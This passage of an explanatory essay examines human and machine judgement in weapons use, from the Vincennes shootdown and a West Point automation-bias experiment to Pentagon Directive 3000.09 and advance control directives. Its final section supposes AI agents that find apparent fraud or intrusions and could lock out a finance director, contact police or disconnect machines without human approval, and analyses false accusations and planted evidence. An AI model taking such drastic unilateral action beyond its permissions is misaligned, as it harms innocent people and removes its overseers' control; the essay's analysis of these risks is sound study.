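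The opposite reading, that the crew trusted the machine too much, has a similar problem, because no computer identified the aircraft as an F-14. An operator typed that label, which then appeared on the large displays beside computer-generated symbols. An officer reading them could easily have trusted a colleague's guess as if it came from the computer. The identification supervisor also relied on a readout that was probably showing him a reply from the airfield. The crew did misplace some trust in their equipment, but they mostly trusted each other. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 is a better example, because the computer itself misclassified that aircraft.

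Neither reading shows that a more automated ship would have spared the airliner. A computer with the right altitude and code still needs a rule for acting on them. Crowe held that an attacker might climb, follow an airway and send a civil code. A machine programmed on that view could have fired even with perfect data, and might have done so at 20 miles, where Rogers hesitated. A machine programmed to treat a steady climb and a civil code as good evidence of an airliner would have held fire, but it would also have held fire against an attacker who imitated one.

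### An experiment with cadets

Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers are more or less likely than civilians to follow bad advice from a computer, a mistake known as automation bias. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to take a survey, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

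Participants identified pictured aircraft as their own side's or an adversary's, using the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the tail. After five practice rounds they had ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

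The table covers the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check it. The last row is an estimate adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not change to the AI's correct answer | 44.4% | 45.1% |
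| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. Members of the public scored barely better than chance in the practice task, so they had good reason to take advice, but the gap remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores. The reason for the gap is less clear. The cadets knew more about AI and answered three years later than the public, and Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove military education made the difference.

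Their figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. They say the comparison covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. If so, the cadets' first answers were wrong in at least 44 per cent of those rounds, although they had got 77 per cent right in the practice rounds. The practice rounds were easier, which could explain the gap, but more likely the count includes people whose first answers were already right. In that case the 44 per cent is poor evidence that cadets distrust algorithms.

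Across the experiment, cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1 per cent) as for an AI (6.5 per cent), but nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as well tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6). Trusting a well-tested source more is sensible, and Kahn and colleagues count it in the cadets' favour. In this experiment, however, the description did not indicate whether the advice was accurate, because the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random. The air-warfare adviser on the Vincennes had similarly believed shipmates he knew to be reliable.

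The experiment could not reproduce the officer's main failure, which was not looking at the altitude. Every participant had the picture in front of him and nothing else to do, whereas the officer on the Vincennes had to think to check a console for the evidence while he was also talking on the radio.

### Machines that defend ships and bases

Missiles and swarms of drones can arrive faster than a crew can assess them, and American policy has long allowed machines to fire at them. The Pentagon's main rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and test their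 systems realistically. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before development and again before the forces can use it.

The drafters exempted several kinds of weapon from this senior review. One exemption covers weapons that defend crewed ships or staffed bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which leave very little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers. An operator must supervise such a weapon, and its targets must be equipment rather than people. It still needs testing and ordinary approval, and its users must still obey the law of war and their rules of engagement.

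In the 2012 edition, the Department of Defense limited the self-defence exemption to weapons that protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases. The 2023 edition extended it to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. One analyst told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

The break-even formula from the Fogarty verdict, A ÷ (A + D), shows why this extension matters. A is the number of people a wrong shot would kill, and D is the number a successful attack would kill. For an incoming missile, A is zero because nobody is aboard, so even a small chance of attack justifies firing. If an uncrewed vessel is approached by an aircraft that may have people aboard, D is zero and the threshold is 100 per cent, so nothing short of certainty justifies shooting the aircraft down to save the vessel. The calculation changes if other people depend on the vessel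 for protection.

The exemption does not clearly separate these situations. It limits the weapon to "materiel targets", which rules out aiming at people but could include an aircraft with people inside it. The directive also requires autonomous weapons to stop, or get operator input, if they cannot complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. This requirement would not have protected Flight 655, which flew straight into the area any commander of the Vincennes would have wanted to defend.

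Much therefore depends on what the supervising operator can do in the time available. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a statement in which American diplomats told other governments that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little, if any, judgement. Rogers did more than that, holding fire at 20 miles because he saw a gap in the evidence. But he had no better information when he turned the key, and an operator supervising an automatic weapon might have only seconds to notice such a gap.

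Orders alone can also separate a supervised weapon from an independent one. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because doctrine and policy restrict their use. The Iranian operator who shot down Flight 752 was apparently under a similar restriction, and nothing physically stopped him from ignoring it.

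### Pressure to move faster

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. His memorandum also told the armed forces to adopt AI faster and reversed several of the previous administration's oversight requirements, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked what would limit the danger if the Pentagon shortened testing or left commanders less able to exercise judgement. Congress was also drafting its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Senate's version as more detailed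 and the House version as more deferential to the Pentagon.

A review by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, suggests that written principles do not always reach the people building these systems. It surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the office that teaches these principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

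### Orders written before the fight

Another proposal is for commanders to set out in advance what an autonomous system may do in situations that will unfold too fast, or too slowly, for people to follow. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, calls this an "advance control directive". She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients set out what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

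Devitt proposes that commanders first work with an autonomous system in simulations, exercises and trials. Engineers would slow down a fast system, such as one that responds to cyber attacks, so that people could examine each of its decisions. They would speed up a slow one, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol. The commanders would then authorise a set of actions without time pressure, and investigators could later compare what the system did with what the commanders had authorised. Devitt leaves the legal and ethical limits for each weapon to others, and treats it as an open question whether autonomous systems behave predictably enough for the method to work.

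The 1988 Gulf rules of engagement were also orders written in advance, but they left the hardest judgement, whether an aircraft showed hostile intent, to a captain in combat. A machine's orders would have to be more specific. Somebody in an office, with the airline timetable at hand, would have to decide in advance what the ship should do about a climbing aircraft that sends a civilian transponder code, does not answer the radio and is half an hour behind schedule.

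Careful planning can still produce a bad rule. Fogarty had weeks to think when he suggested presuming aircraft harmless only above 25,000 feet, a rule that would not have protected Flight 655. The medical comparison is also imperfect, because a patient who writes an advance directive accepts risks to himself, whereas a commander who writes one for a weapon imposes risks on other people. Airline passengers would have no say in the document, so their interests would depend on whoever reviews it.

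An enemy who learned the rules could also exploit them. If a ship's weapons always spared climbing aircraft, an attacker would climb to avoid being fired on. Commanders could keep the rules secret or vary them, but airline pilots would then find it harder to know how to stay safe.

### AI agents that suspect an attack or a crime

The case also bears on AI agents, which are AI models that can take actions such as sending messages, moving files or changing who has access to a computer. Directive 3000.09 would not cover most of them, because it excludes cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapons. An agent may still come across something that looks like an attack or a serious crime while doing other work, and have the means to act against the person who appears responsible.

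Suppose a company gives an AI agent its accounts to sort. The agent finds large payments to a firm that seems to have no staff or premises, and it could lock the finance director out of the system or write to the police. The payments may be fraudulent, but they may also be lawful payments to a subsidiary whose records are in another folder, or part of a test of the company's auditors. Like the officers who watched a map that did not show altitudes, the agent has only some of the relevant information. It may be unable to telephone the firm or ask a colleague who has worked at the company for years.

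Somebody may also have planted the evidence. The Gulf guidance warned captains about attackers who behaved normally to avoid being fired on. An agent with the power to lock people out also faces the opposite danger, because a rival or an intruder could forge records to make it act against an innocent person. The same danger exists for weapons. According to his office, Senator Gallego asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had assessed efforts by adversaries to cause or exploit incidents involving autonomous weapons to undermine American basing and overflight rights.

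The table compares Rogers's position with that of such an agent.

| On the Vincennes | For an AI agent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile intent removed the duty to identify the aircraft | An instruction to prevent serious harm could override the agent's other limits once it believed harm was coming | Yes |
| Intelligence warnings had prepared the crew for an F-14 | An instruction to look for fraud could make ordinary payments seem suspicious | Yes, but developers can rerun the same case without the instruction |
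| Less agreed on the basis of the ship's own report | A manager might approve an action after reading only the agent's summary | Yes |
| The captain had to protect several hundred people aboard | The agent has no crew to save, though other people may be in danger | Only if others are at risk |
| Rogers had less than four minutes | The agent can often wait for a person | Often not |
| One captain made one decision | Many copies of the same model may face similar evidence | No, the error can spread much further |

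Because an AI agent can be copied many times, even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copies of an agent carry out a million tasks, 100 of which involve a serious crime. The agent recognises 95 of the crimes and wrongly suspects only one innocent user in 1,000. It would accuse about 1,000 innocent people, more than ten for every criminal it caught. A human accountant with the same error rate would make very few false accusations in a career.

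Copies are also poor at checking each other. A second copy that reads the same records and tends to make the same mistake will agree almost as often when the accusation is wrong as when it is right, so its agreement, like Less's concurrence, barely changes the odds. A second opinion is worth more from someone who can open the missing folder or ask the supplier. One advantage of copying is that developers can correct a fault in every copy, whereas a navy has to train each crew.

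### When waiting costs lives

The argument for delegation is that somebody may be hurt while the agent or the weapon waits. The cost of waiting for a check can be compared with the cost of acting at once. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, L the harm it would do, W the harm of acting against an innocent target, and q the chance that the harm happens before the check is finished. If the check is reliable, waiting is the better choice when:

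p × q × L < (1 − p) × W

Suppose the threat is 90 per cent likely to be real and both kinds of harm are equally bad. Waiting is then better only if q, the chance that the harm happens first, is below about 11 per cent. For the agent with the accounts, q is usually close to zero, because the payments have already left and a few hours will change little. For a crew with a missile coming in, q is close to one and W may be close to zero, so making the weapon wait for a person protects nobody.

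The men on the Stark were in that position. Their automatic Phalanx gun was on standby, and a rule that always required a person's approval would have left the ship just as exposed. Jamming adds to the problem. An article in War on the Rocks argues that American forces preparing for a Pacific war without reliable communications will increasingly need autonomous weapons, and that people can exercise their judgement when they authorise force, before launching a weapon. A commander who insists on approving every shot by radio is in effect choosing to leave a ship or base undefended when the radio fails.

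Hegseth applied similar reasoning to equipment in a memorandum on defences against drones, signed on 28 September 2026. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using such a system, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memorandum speeds up approval of the equipment but does not change the rules for using it. Requiring a signed explanation makes it harder for officials to refuse out of habit. But if they can approve requests without one, they have a reason to say yes when unsure, much as the navy's experience with the Stark gave captains a reason to fire.

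Some AI agents also face threats that develop in seconds. An intruder in a computer network may copy or destroy files long before an engineer wakes up, so an agent that is only allowed to send an alert will sometimes be unable to prevent the damage. Letting it disconnect the affected machine is easier to justify than letting it accuse someone or strike back, because an engineer can reconnect the machine in the morning. Even this depends on what the machine does, since disconnecting one that holds a hospital's patient records on a false alarm could harm patients that night.
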